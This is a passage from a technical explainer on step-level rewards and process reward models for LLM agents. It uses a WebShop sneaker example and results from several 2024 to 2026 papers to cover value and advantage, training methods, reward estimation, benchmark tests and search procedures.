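# Using step-level rewards in LLM agents for planning, search and training

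## Step rewards and what can be done with them

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment. It searches a shop, runs a command or edits a file, reads the response, and acts again, often for dozens of rounds. Developers usually score the whole attempt by its result, such as whether the tests pass or the order matches the request. This single score is the outcome reward. A step reward is a score for one action within the attempt, and a process reward model (PRM) is a model trained or prompted to produce step rewards.

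Step rewards are part of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) traces PRMs back to models that verified or re-ranked chains of written reasoning. Researchers have since trained PRMs to score the actions of web agents and other tool users. People most often use these scores to pick the best of several sampled attempts and discard the rest. This works, but it reduces the scores for individual actions to a single decision about whether to keep the whole attempt. Three quantities from reinforcement learning and a small example show what is lost.

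### An agent task with one reward at the end

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) models the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, which for a language model means the instruction plus everything it has read and done so far. It picks an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation. Adding both to the history gives the next state, sₜ₊₁. The agent's policy, π, is its probability of choosing each action in each state. When the run ends, the environment gives one outcome reward R between 0 and 1, and every earlier step receives zero.

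Scoring individual steps is easier for ordinary chat models than for agents. As Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, training on human preferences treats the prompt as the only state and the reply as the only action, so a score for the reply is also a score for the step. An agent takes many steps, so a score for the whole run doesn't show how good each step was. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical run at 5 to 20 turns for simple shopping and household tasks and at 20 to more than 100 for repairing real software.

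*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. One instruction asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has soft soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the same action on a given page always leads to the same next page. Clicking "Buy" ends the run and triggers the only reward, which depends on how many of the requested features the product has. A sneaker that meets every requirement except the colour earns 0.75, but the agent can't tell from this score which click went wrong.

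### Value, action value and advantage

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions. With a single reward R at the end, they reduce to three lines (E stands for the average over many runs):

- Value: V(s) = E[R | state s]. Will this succeed, if the agent carries on as it usually does?
- Action value: Q(s, a) = E[R | state s, action a]. Will this succeed if the agent does *a* now and then carries on as usual?
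- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Was this step better than usual?

When transitions are deterministic, taking action aₜ always leads to the same next state, and the action value is simply the value of that state. The advantage is then the change in value across the step:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In a less predictable environment, the change in value also depends on luck. A page may fail to load after a sensible click, so only the average change over many such clicks gives the advantage.

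This example uses a simplified version of the sneaker task with made-up values. An order earns a reward of 1 if it meets the whole request and 0 otherwise, so value is the chance of success. Once the run is finished, the last value is the reward.

| Step | What the agent does | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
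| 2 | Opens a canvas shoe that is not waterproof | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Follows a link from that page to a waterproof model | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Buys it in the right colour | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

The value is only 0.7 with the right shoe on the screen because it depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the shop. Three times in ten, this agent goes on to pick the wrong colour or leave the page. The same state would have a higher value for a better agent, so buying would have a smaller advantage. The 0.6 after the search is likewise an average over everything the agent might click next. If it opens the canvas shoe half the time, its other clicks must lead to states with an average value of 0.9.

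The four advantages add up to 0.5 because each intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only the outcome (1.0) minus the starting value (0.5). The step advantages therefore divide up the amount by which the run beat expectations. A step's advantage can be misleading on its own, though. Step 3 has the highest advantage of the four, but most of what it did was repair step 2, and the two steps together raised the value only from 0.6 to 0.7.

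Action value and advantage rank options in the same order when they all start from the same state, since V(s) is then the same for each. The rankings can differ when the options start from different states. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from mathematical reasoning with two half-finished solutions, one more promising than the other. A step from the more promising solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from the weaker one raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks steps by Q and keeps only a few keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because Q reflects how promising the starting state was as well as how much the step helped.

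### What a PRM's score means, and best-of-N

In the literature, "reward" has a looser meaning than in these formulas. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2026) contrasts outcome reward models, which judge only final answers, with process reward models (PRMs), which judge steps or partial solutions. A PRM's score may estimate an action value, an advantage or plain correctness, depending on where its training labels came from, and a user has to know which before doing arithmetic with it. For example, a label of −1 for a wrong step does not mean that the probability of success fell by 1.

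The simplest use of any such scorer is best-of-N, which samples N complete runs and keeps the one with the highest score. If each run succeeds with probability p and the scorer makes no mistakes, the chosen run succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With four runs, the shopping agent's success rate would rise from 50% (p = 0.5) to about 94%.

Real scorers fall well short of a perfect selector, and step scores can help them. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-8 selection on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and file handling. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as judge, selecting runs by predicted outcome alone reached 56.6%. Using step labels to choose among the runs that the judge expected to succeed raised this to 64.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%. The reported percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the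 gain four questions. The gain ranges from one to eight questions across the five judges tested, so the evidence that step labels help looks stronger than the estimate of how much they help.

Even here, most of the information goes unused. Xi and colleagues, for instance, rank complete runs by the PRM's score for the final step, so the −0.3 in the sneaker run would not affect its rank.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

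Best-of-N leaves the agent as it was. Policy-gradient training changes it. The trainer samples runs and then adjusts the model's parameters so that each action becomes more or less probable, in proportion to a weight:

change in parameters ∝ sum over steps of weightₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. A positive weight makes the action more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. Schulman and colleagues list several weights that push in the same direction on average, including the total reward of the run and the advantage of the step. These weights differ in how much noise they produce, and the exact advantage produces close to the least possible. The exact advantage is unknown in practice, so training methods differ largely in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual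 choice for language models, trains a second network, typically about as large as the agent, to predict value.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without that second network. For each task the trainer samples a group of runs and compares each run's reward with the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

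Every token (word fragment) that the model wrote in run i gets the same weight, Aᵢ. Suppose the shopping agent makes eight attempts and four succeed. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero. The sneaker run succeeded, so all four of its steps get +1, and the update makes each of them more probable, including the click on the canvas shoe.

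The method can still learn to avoid clicking the canvas shoe, but it needs many runs. Seven in ten runs that include this click fail, and the click gets a negative weight in each of them, so over enough runs the negative weights outweigh the positive ones. Zhang describes the same problem in failed runs, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gives the same penalty to dozens of correct actions after it.

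### What filtering keeps and discards

Filtering is even coarser. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection sampling fine-tuning as a standard way to train agents. A developer collects runs, keeps those that passed the final check, and trains a model to imitate every action in them. Each step therefore gets a weight of 1 if its run succeeded and 0 if the run failed.

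The sneaker run passed, so the filter keeps all of it. The model learns to search, open the canvas shoe, recover and buy with equal emphasis, because the filter ignores the step rewards of +0.1, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3. If a second run started with the same search and opened the same canvas shoe but never recovered, the filter would discard all of it, including the good search.

Both kinds of loss occur in real data. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents on four benchmarks. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were wrong or harmful, depending on the benchmark. In failed runs, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps were correct. Selecting pairs of runs for training by outcome has the same weakness. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching documents and trains them on pairs of runs, with one run in each pair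 preferred over the other. When pairs were selected by outcome alone, the preferred run was successful but contained a flawed step in 19.8% of cases. Selecting pairs with a PRM cut this to 10.7%.

The discarded portion can be large. Slinko and colleagues worked with about 25,000 recorded attempts at software tasks, of which 61% had failed. They used another language model as a critic, which marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs and 7.1% in failed runs as harmful. Both figures are probably too low, because the critic caught only 28% of the steps that people had labelled harmful in a sample.

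They then measured what the losses cost, by training a model in several ways and testing it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| All runs, every step | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only (filtering) | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs without their harmful steps | 32.2% |
| Both kinds of run, all without their harmful steps | 29.4% |

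"Without" here means that the model still reads the harmful step as context but does not learn to produce it, so the recovery steps it learns from still follow the errors they correct. Including the failed runs in this way added 1.3 points over filtering, a modest gain given that retraining with a different random seed moved scores by 1.1 points on average. Surprisingly, removing the marked steps from successful runs as well made the results worse, as the last row shows. A likely reason is that the critic's "harmful" verdicts agreed with the human labels only 60% of the time. When the critic wrongly marks a step in a successful run, a useful training example is lost. These results suggest that the useful steps filtering discards matter more than the bad ones it keeps, at least until the labels improve.

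### Why a good step is harder to define for agents

In mathematics, a checker can often tell whether a line of working follows from the previous lines. But Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress towards success rather than correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer. A correct step is much harder to define for agents than for mathematics.

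Xi and colleagues give two examples from the web. An agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page and log in, a detour without which the task cannot succeed. An exact value function would score the detour correctly, because it measures the chance of success and not the distance to the target page. The detour is a problem for scorers that judge a step by how it looks, which may well include a language model reading one step at a time.

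Other mistakes cannot be undone. Fan and colleagues stress that a tool call may send an email or delete a file, which they see as a main difference between tool use and mathematics, where a solver can backtrack. Both kinds of mistake can occur in the same environment. WebShop has buttons that undo a click and a "Buy" button that ends the run, so how much harm a wrong click does depends on the button.

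Exploration also makes steps hard to label, because an agent in an unfamiliar system has to try things and many attempts turn up nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore added a neutral label, 0, between +1 for a step that advances the task and −1 for one that harms it. For example, a request to a valid web address that returns an error gets a 0, because the agent did nothing wrong but made no progress. The language models they tested as judges were least accurate on these neutral steps and often labeled them +1.

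Finally, the record of a run may not contain enough information to determine whether a step helped. A database or web server has internal state that the agent never sees, and an action that was the best choice given the available information can look like a mistake in hindsight. Zhang shows this formally by constructing two environments that produce identical records of text, actions and rewards, although the same action helps in one and hurts in the other, so no scorer that reads only the record can distinguish them.

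### Uses and the quantity each one needs

Zheng and colleagues sort the uses of PRMs into two families: guiding the model while it runs and providing rewards for reinforcement learning. Sorting by what the signal must measure is more practical for someone who already has a step signal, because a score good enough for one use can be useless for another. For example, scores used to rank candidate clicks can be on any scale, but a rule that stops a run when success becomes unlikely needs a score that works as a probability.

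| Use | Quantity it needs | In the sneaker run |
|---|---|---|
| Search and planning | Action value of each candidate step, before the agent commits to one | The canvas shoe leads to 0.3; the other links average 0.9 |
| Steering a run in progress | Value of the current state, on a scale that means the same thing in every run | The fall to 0.3 after step 2 is a cue to go back |
| Shaping the training objective | A score for each state, whose change becomes extra reward | +0.1, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3, added to the final reward |
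| Crediting single steps | Advantage of each step | Only step 2 becomes less probable |
| Teaching from reasons | The explanation behind the score, in words | "Canvas is not waterproof; check the material first" |

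## Obtaining step rewards and testing them before use

The sneaker example used invented values. A real agent needs estimated ones, and the methods for estimating them differ in the resources they require and the errors they tend to make.

### Repeated rollouts from a state

The most direct method is to return to a state s, let the agent carry on from there n times, and average the outcome rewards:

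V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

If each of n rollouts succeeds with probability p, this estimate is right on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. In the worst case, p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 with 4 rollouts and 0.125 with 16, so using four times as many rollouts halves the typical error.

A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so it includes the noise of both. The click on the canvas shoe lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.3. With 4 rollouts from each state, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.34, which is larger than the drop. The estimates would show no drop, or a rise, about 29% of the time. With 16 rollouts this falls to about 6%. The opening search has a true advantage of only +0.1, so even 16 rollouts leave its sign uncertain.

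Rollouts are resource-intensive for agents because each one uses the environment as well as the model. Labelling every state of a 20-step run with 16 rollouts each takes 320 continuations, or about 3,200 agent steps if continuations average ten steps. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by arranging the rollouts in a tree. Its algorithm moves from the start of the task to a promising state, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited. There it samples several next actions, merges identical ones and runs complete continuations from each new state. It then averages the results back up the tree, so each continuation contributes to the value of every state above it. *AgentRM* then trains a language model to predict these values, so scoring a new state takes one pass through that model.

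Rollouts measure how useful a step is to the agent that continues from it, so a step based on false reasoning scores well if the agent usually recovers. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) makes this criticism of Math-Shepherd, an early set of rollout labels for mathematics. The effect shows up on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists two scorers with the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 28.9 out of 100, and the one trained on human labels scores 56.5. This matters when the goal is to find errors. In search and credit assignment, a step's value is defined as its usefulness to the agent, so rollouts measure the right quantity, though the labels go out of date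 as the agent improves.

### Temporal-difference estimates

Temporal-difference learning does not require going back to earlier states. It trains a value model V̂ on ordinary runs, moving the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual reward R. The estimated advantage of a step, δₜ, is the change in V̂ across the step, with R in place of the final value. One run yields a label for every step, but any error in V̂ passes into the labels. Suppose V̂ has not yet learned that canvas lets in water, and gives the canvas page 0.6 instead of 0.3. The bad click is then labelled 0 instead of −0.3, and the recovery +0.1 instead of +0.4.

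Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation reduces this bias by adding in later differences:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on V̂. With λ = 1, the sum reduces to R − V̂(sₜ), which no longer depends on the later predictions but includes all the random variation in the rest of the run. The canvas click would get 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, because this run happened to recover. Intermediate values of λ trade bias against noise, and Xi and colleagues label the steps for AgentPRM this way.

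### Rewards implied by a model trained on outcomes

A developer can also take a language model, train a copy of it on nothing but the results of complete runs, and read step rewards off the difference between the two:

rₜ = β log [π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π_ref is the original model, π_θ is the trained copy and β is a scaling constant. Training adjusts π_θ until the rewards in a run add up to approximately its outcome. An action gets a positive reward if training has made it more probable. If training halves the probability of clicking the canvas shoe and β is 0.1, the click gets a reward of 0.1 × log 0.5, or about −0.07. In theory, the reward is the change in action value from one step to the next, so Xia and colleagues treat it as an advantage.

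The labels require only complete runs with known results, and Xia and colleagues sampled 16 per task. But training constrains only the total score, and many ways of dividing it among the steps fit the outcomes equally well. Fan and colleagues trained such a scorer on 197,000 mathematical solutions, and it reached 41.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.8 for the same base model when they prompted it to judge the steps.

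### Prompted judges and rubrics

A prompted judge is a language model that reads the task, the history and a step, and gives a verdict on the step. It needs no training, but requires one model call per step or one long call per run. Its usual error is leniency. In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues found that the strongest proprietary judge and the strongest open one both overused the +1 label, giving it to harmful steps as well as neutral ones.

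A rubric splits the verdict into criteria worth points, but a language model that writes rubrics adds its own errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers. An early rubric also required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The run failed with 5 points out of 9, but without the three invented criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

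Better rubric design accounted for roughly half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people. The researchers generate the rubric from the task alone, because a model that has already seen the run tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. They also keep the criteria independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake. The process score is the share of points earned over the whole run, which is coarser than a score for each action. It also takes many model calls, one for every screenshot and more for the screenshots that matter to each criterion.

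A judge that only reads an agent's steps will miss some errors. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, April 2026) examined PRMs on data analysis, where an agent writes and runs code. In one case, the agent reported saving a map with a risk zone marked in pink. The code had run and the file existed, but the zone was missing, and the PRM marked the step correct. PRMs also penalized useful steps. An agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message has learned something about the file, but the PRMs often scored such steps as fatal.

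Their own scorer, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code on the data before it gives a verdict. It scores a step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains an error that the agent can correct and 0 if the error is beyond recovery. A larger language model supplied the training labels for more than 7,000 examples, and agreed with people on 86 of 100 spot checks. On DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis questions, choosing among 16 runs gave these results:

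| How the run was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Six existing PRMs | 23.6% to 34.2% |
| Majority vote on the answer | 38.0% |
| DataPRM | 40.9% |

DataPRM beat majority voting by 13 questions. Removing code access or the middle score lowered its result by only a few questions each, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. It is much clearer that the existing PRMs failed, since all of them did worse than majority voting. Running code also makes DataPRM use more tokens, about 21,000 per check compared with 7,000 for GenPRM, which doesn't run code.

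### Rule checks on actions

Where the rules of an environment are fully known, a program can label steps exactly. Pisano and Navigli use puzzles written in PDDL, a formal language that lists what each action requires and what it changes. A planning program finds the shortest solution from any state, and a rule then gives each candidate action one of five rewards:

- 0 if the agent cannot carry the action out
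- 0.25 if the action makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the agent will have to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if the action is valid but wasteful
- 1 if the action belongs to a shortest solution

This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems without using GPUs. However, the labels are grades rather than values, so a dead end gets 0.25 even though the chance of success from there is zero.

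Few real environments come with such a complete description, but partial rules are still useful. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to copy files into a backup folder. The agent passes full file paths to a copying tool that accepts only names in the current folder, when it should have changed folder first. A simple check of the arguments would catch this error without using a model, but it would miss a well-formed command that copies the wrong files.

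### How the sources compare

Xia and colleagues compared three of these sources on nine agent tasks, including web shopping, household chores, text games and tool use. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent made five attempts at each task, and a scorer picked one. The explicit scorer was trained on values from the rollout tree, the implicit scorer on outcomes, and the judge was a prompted model. The training data for the first two scorers covered only three of the nine tasks.

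| Scorer | Average score | Tasks improved, of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 52.7 | – |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 5 |
| Implicit | 54.7 | 6 |
| Explicit | 61.5 | 8 |

The explicit scorer reached 57.6 with only 4,000 labelled states and kept improving up to 353,000. It also raised the score of an agent built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 12.6 points, even though it was not trained on any of that agent's states.

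The judge's poor result is weak evidence about judges in general, because the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model. In AgentProcessBench, models of that size label between 52% and 63% of steps correctly, far below the best judges. The gap between the explicit and implicit scorers is more informative, though part of it may come from the wider exploration in the tree.

Fan and colleagues' method, *TIPS*, uses outcome labels to train a language model to judge individual steps. The model reads a finished run, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the run succeeded. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies this reward to everything the model wrote, including the step labels. Rewarding correct predictions should make the model check steps more carefully, provided that careful checking leads to better predictions.

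In mathematics, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 with 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions. Nearly all of the gain depended on the written reasoning, at least in a related model, which gained 13.9 points with it and 0.7 when it produced labels alone. The gains were smaller on agent runs, where the share of runs in which the model found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%.

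A lower bound from the same work suggests why. The information that the reasoning carries about the validity of the steps is at least

H(outcome) − H(prediction error) − H(outcome | step labels)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts reasoning, and the second depends on how often its prediction is wrong. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone revealed every step label. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at the start and the model is wrong 10% of the time. The first two terms then leave 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In mathematics the third term is close to zero, because a solution made of valid steps is nearly always right. An agent can fail without taking any bad step, for instance by never making a call that the task needed. Once the third term passes 0.53 bits, the bound guarantees nothing.

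Training on outcomes can also go wrong without lowering outcome accuracy. With one of the base models, outcome accuracy kept rising while step labelling peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's answers start to get shorter.

### Scoring value or scoring progress

Whatever the source of a step score, a developer has to decide whether it should estimate the value of the state or the change in value. The argument for estimating the change goes back to Setlur and colleagues, who in 2024 trained scorers to do this and called them process advantage verifiers. They also argued that the change should be measured under a policy different from the agent's own, which they call the prover.

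The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A perfect shopper would recover from the canvas page every time, so its value would be 1 before and after the click, and the click would look harmless. It would also look harmless with a hopeless shopper, which would fail from both pages. A prover in between would succeed less often after the click, and it can be weaker than the agent it helps. In mathematical reasoning, search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than search with an outcome scorer, and reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

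Later work on agents has used both quantities. AgentPRM scores value and progress together. Xia and colleagues trained an explicit scorer that estimates value and an implicit one that estimates progress, but they trained the two on different data, so we can't tell from their comparison which quantity is better to estimate.

Subtracting value estimates gives progress, and adding up progress estimates gives value, but errors accumulate in both calculations. If each estimate is off by about 0.1, independently of the others, the difference between two values is off by about 0.14, enough to hide many real advantages, and the total of 20 progress estimates is off by about 0.45. A developer who wants to stop runs that are failing should therefore train a scorer on value directly, and one who wants to credit single steps should train it on progress.

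### Tests against labelled steps

ToolPRMBench tests whether a scorer can tell a good action from a bad one in the same situation. Each of its 984 cases contains the history of a run, a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one. Li and colleagues collected some of the wrong calls by following a known solution and asking a model for its own next action at one step. They took the others from complete failed runs, after a language model had located the first error and proposed a correction. Three language models voted on each pair, and their result matched human judgement in 96% of a 100-case sample.

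Random guessing scores 50%, and PRMs made for mathematics or web browsing score between 49% and 53%. The best general-purpose model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, reaches 75.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained for the purpose has the top score, 78.6%, but its lead depends on the source of the test cases. Its training data came from two of the four source benchmarks. On the other two it scores 84.7% and 73.3%, against 91.5% and 93.0% for Claude. Nearly all of its advantage comes from one source, BFCL, where it scores 86.4% and every proprietary model scores below chance. Since those models are otherwise capable, they may be judging actions by a different standard from the one used for the labels.

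Performance on ToolPRMBench carries over to actual use. When Li and colleagues used different scorers to choose among eight samples, those that did better on the benchmark improved the agent more, and those that scored below 50% often made it worse.

AgentProcessBench is more demanding, since a judge must label every step of a run without an alternative to compare it with. Its runs come from five models attempting 200 tasks. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. An error is labelled −1, and so is every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking judged each step on its own instead of applying this rule, its success in choosing among eight GAIA runs fell by 13 points, to 50.9%. A weaker judge did slightly better without the rule, perhaps because it could not follow the chain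 of errors reliably.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in thinking mode, labels 81.6% of steps correctly but finds the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The best open model scores 68.5% and 52.0%. The first-error scores slightly overstate the judges' ability, because a judge that never reports an error still gets credit for every run without one. The judges tested on both benchmarks date from early 2026 or before, so the best scores today are probably higher.

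How well a judge can score depends on how much people agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues had two people assess each of 106 web-browsing runs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 on whether the run had succeeded. On whether the agent had carried out the task well, it was 0.45 for direct yes-or-no verdicts and 0.36 when rubric scores were converted to verdicts with a cut-off at 0.8. The cut-off exaggerated the disagreement, since the underlying scores differed by only 0.21 on average. Their verifier's kappa with people on this second question was 0.43, about the same as between people.

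Process labels aren't always this uncertain. In AgentProcessBench, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.767, though the tasks were different and the annotators had detailed rules, training and suggested labels from three language models. A second group that worked without the suggestions still matched the original labels on 84% of steps. A team testing its own scorer should first have two people label the same runs, because a scorer's agreement with those labels means little beyond the level at which the two people agree with each other.

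### A good selector can be a bad teacher

Best-of-N selection is the easiest test to run, but it misses faults that ruin training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two scorers of complete software-repair runs. The first improved the agent by 4.7 points and the second by 4.5 when they were used to pick the best run. But when they were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the first gave steady improvement and the second made training collapse.

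Selection depends only on which run scores highest, whereas training uses every score. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, and the first two succeed. One scorer gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The first run scores highest with both. But the second scorer's average is 0.65, so training on its scores with GRPO would make the successful second run less probable and both failed runs more probable.

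The problem shows up in both AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and the two scorers' AUCs differed by 0.095. Calibration error measures how far scores are from actual success rates, for instance when runs scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time. The calibration error was three times as large for the scorer that failed.

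Shum and colleagues then trained the same agent with four kinds of reward. The poorly calibrated scorer in this comparison also had a lower AUC, although it was about as good at selecting runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four benchmarks after training:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
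| Software tests plus good scorer | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Good scorer only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Software tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The bad scorer was worse on both measures, so the experiment can't show which one caused the harm. Poor ordering is the more likely cause, because group-relative training cancels out a scorer's general tendency to score too high but doesn't correct a wrong ranking. The scorers here judged complete runs, but the argument applies at least as strongly to step rewards, since training on them uses many more scores per run.

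### When the effect of a step can be known

Agreement with human labels shows that a scorer judges steps as people do. It doesn't show that the steps had the effect that people suppose. Zhang sets out when anyone can know that effect, defining it as a difference between two actions taken from the same state:

Δ = E[R after action a − R after action a′ | same state, same way of continuing]

The effect of clicking the canvas shoe depends on the alternative, a′. From the search results, that click leads to a value of 0.3, and the other links lead to an average of 0.9, so its effect compared with the other links is −0.6. The advantage is the effect compared with a fresh choice by the agent, which would pick the canvas shoe again half the time, so it is −0.3.

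Zhang shows that if an experimenter restores the full state from before the step, tries both actions and continues in the same way each time, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of Δ. The state includes databases, files and login sessions that the agent never sees, and giving the model the same text again restores none of these. In WebShop, repeating the same clicks from the start restores the state, but on a live site restoring it may be impossible. Zhang also recommends running identical branches more than once to learn how much results vary when nothing has changed.

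The negative result, that a log alone can hide whether a step helped or hurt, rests on a simple construction. Imagine a helpdesk where half the accounts are on a new billing system and half on an old one. A router that knows the difference sends new accounts to tool 1 and old accounts to tool 0. The log doesn't record the billing system, the text is the same in every case, and every request succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log:

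| Account (hidden) | Tool used | Result in the log | World A: the other tool would have | World B: the other tool would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 1 | Success | Failed | Succeeded |
| Old system | 0 | Success | Succeeded | Failed |

In world A, using tool 1 instead of tool 0 turns failure into success for new accounts and makes no difference for old ones, so its average effect is +1/2. In world B, it makes no difference for new accounts and turns success into failure for old ones, so its average effect is −1/2. Each kind of account has only ever received one tool, so telling the two worlds apart requires trying the other one. A longer log would not help, nor would recording the billing system.

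For this reason, Zhang treats the outputs of PRMs and judges as predictions of an effect until someone has checked them against such experiments. A spot check is practical where the environment can be reset. Taking 50 steps and running 16 continuations from the chosen action and 16 from an alternative at each step requires 1,600 continuations. Individual estimates would still be noisy, but the check would show whether the scorer predicts the correct sign for steps with large effects.

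### Which test matters for which use

| Use | Most relevant test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N complete runs | Success rate of the chosen run, at the N planned for use | Results get worse as N grows |
| Search and planning | Good and bad actions from the same state, as in ToolPRMBench | Accuracy near 50% |
| Steering or stopping a run | Calibration at each stage of a run, and first-error accuracy | States scored 0.2 often end in success |
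| Shaping the training objective | AUC on the current agent's own runs, then a short trial of training | Failed runs often outscore successful ones |
| Crediting single steps | Agreement in sign with restored-state experiments | Steps with a negative score turn out to help |
| Teaching from reasons | First-error accuracy, and a human check of the explanations | Correct labels with wrong explanations |

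## Searching and planning ahead with step scores

Search uses the scorer while the agent is still choosing its steps, instead of after it has finished as in best-of-N. In the sneaker task, a scorer that gave the canvas shoe 0.3 and the other links 0.9 would have kept the agent off the canvas page. Like best-of-N, search doesn't change the agent itself, so a bad score can spoil the current run but doesn't affect later ones.

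### Three procedures

People use "search", "planning" and "lookahead" loosely for three procedures, which differ in how much the agent does for real before it commits. The simplest is re-ranking:

1. Sample K candidate next actions from the agent in its current state.
2. Score each candidate without executing it.
3. Execute the one with the highest score, read the response, and start again.

The environment receives one action per step, as it would without a scorer, so re-ranking works wherever the agent works. However, the scorer has to judge each action before the environment returns its result.

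Search over real branches follows several courses of action in the environment. Beam search with N branches and M candidates per branch goes as follows:

1. Sample M next actions from each of the N states kept so far.
2. Score all N × M candidates.
3. Keep the N best and execute each in its own copy of the environment.
4. Repeat until the branches end, and return the run with the highest score.

An 8×8 search thus scores 64 candidates per step and keeps eight.

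Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also works with real branches. It grows the kind of tree that Xia and colleagues used to label states, with repeated rollouts and averages passed back up, but uses it to choose an action. When the budget runs out, the search returns the option with the best record. To decide which action to follow down the tree, a common rule picks the one with the highest value of

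Q̄(s, a) + c √(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

where Q̄ is the action's average score so far, n(s) counts visits to the state, n(s, a) counts tries of the action, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose one link has averaged 0.6 over eight tries and another has averaged 0.5 over two. With c = 0.5 the totals are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search returns to the less-tried link even though its average is lower. A step score can also replace the rollout. That saves finishing every run, but the search then depends on scores for unfinished work.

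Simulated lookahead replaces the environment with a model's predictions:

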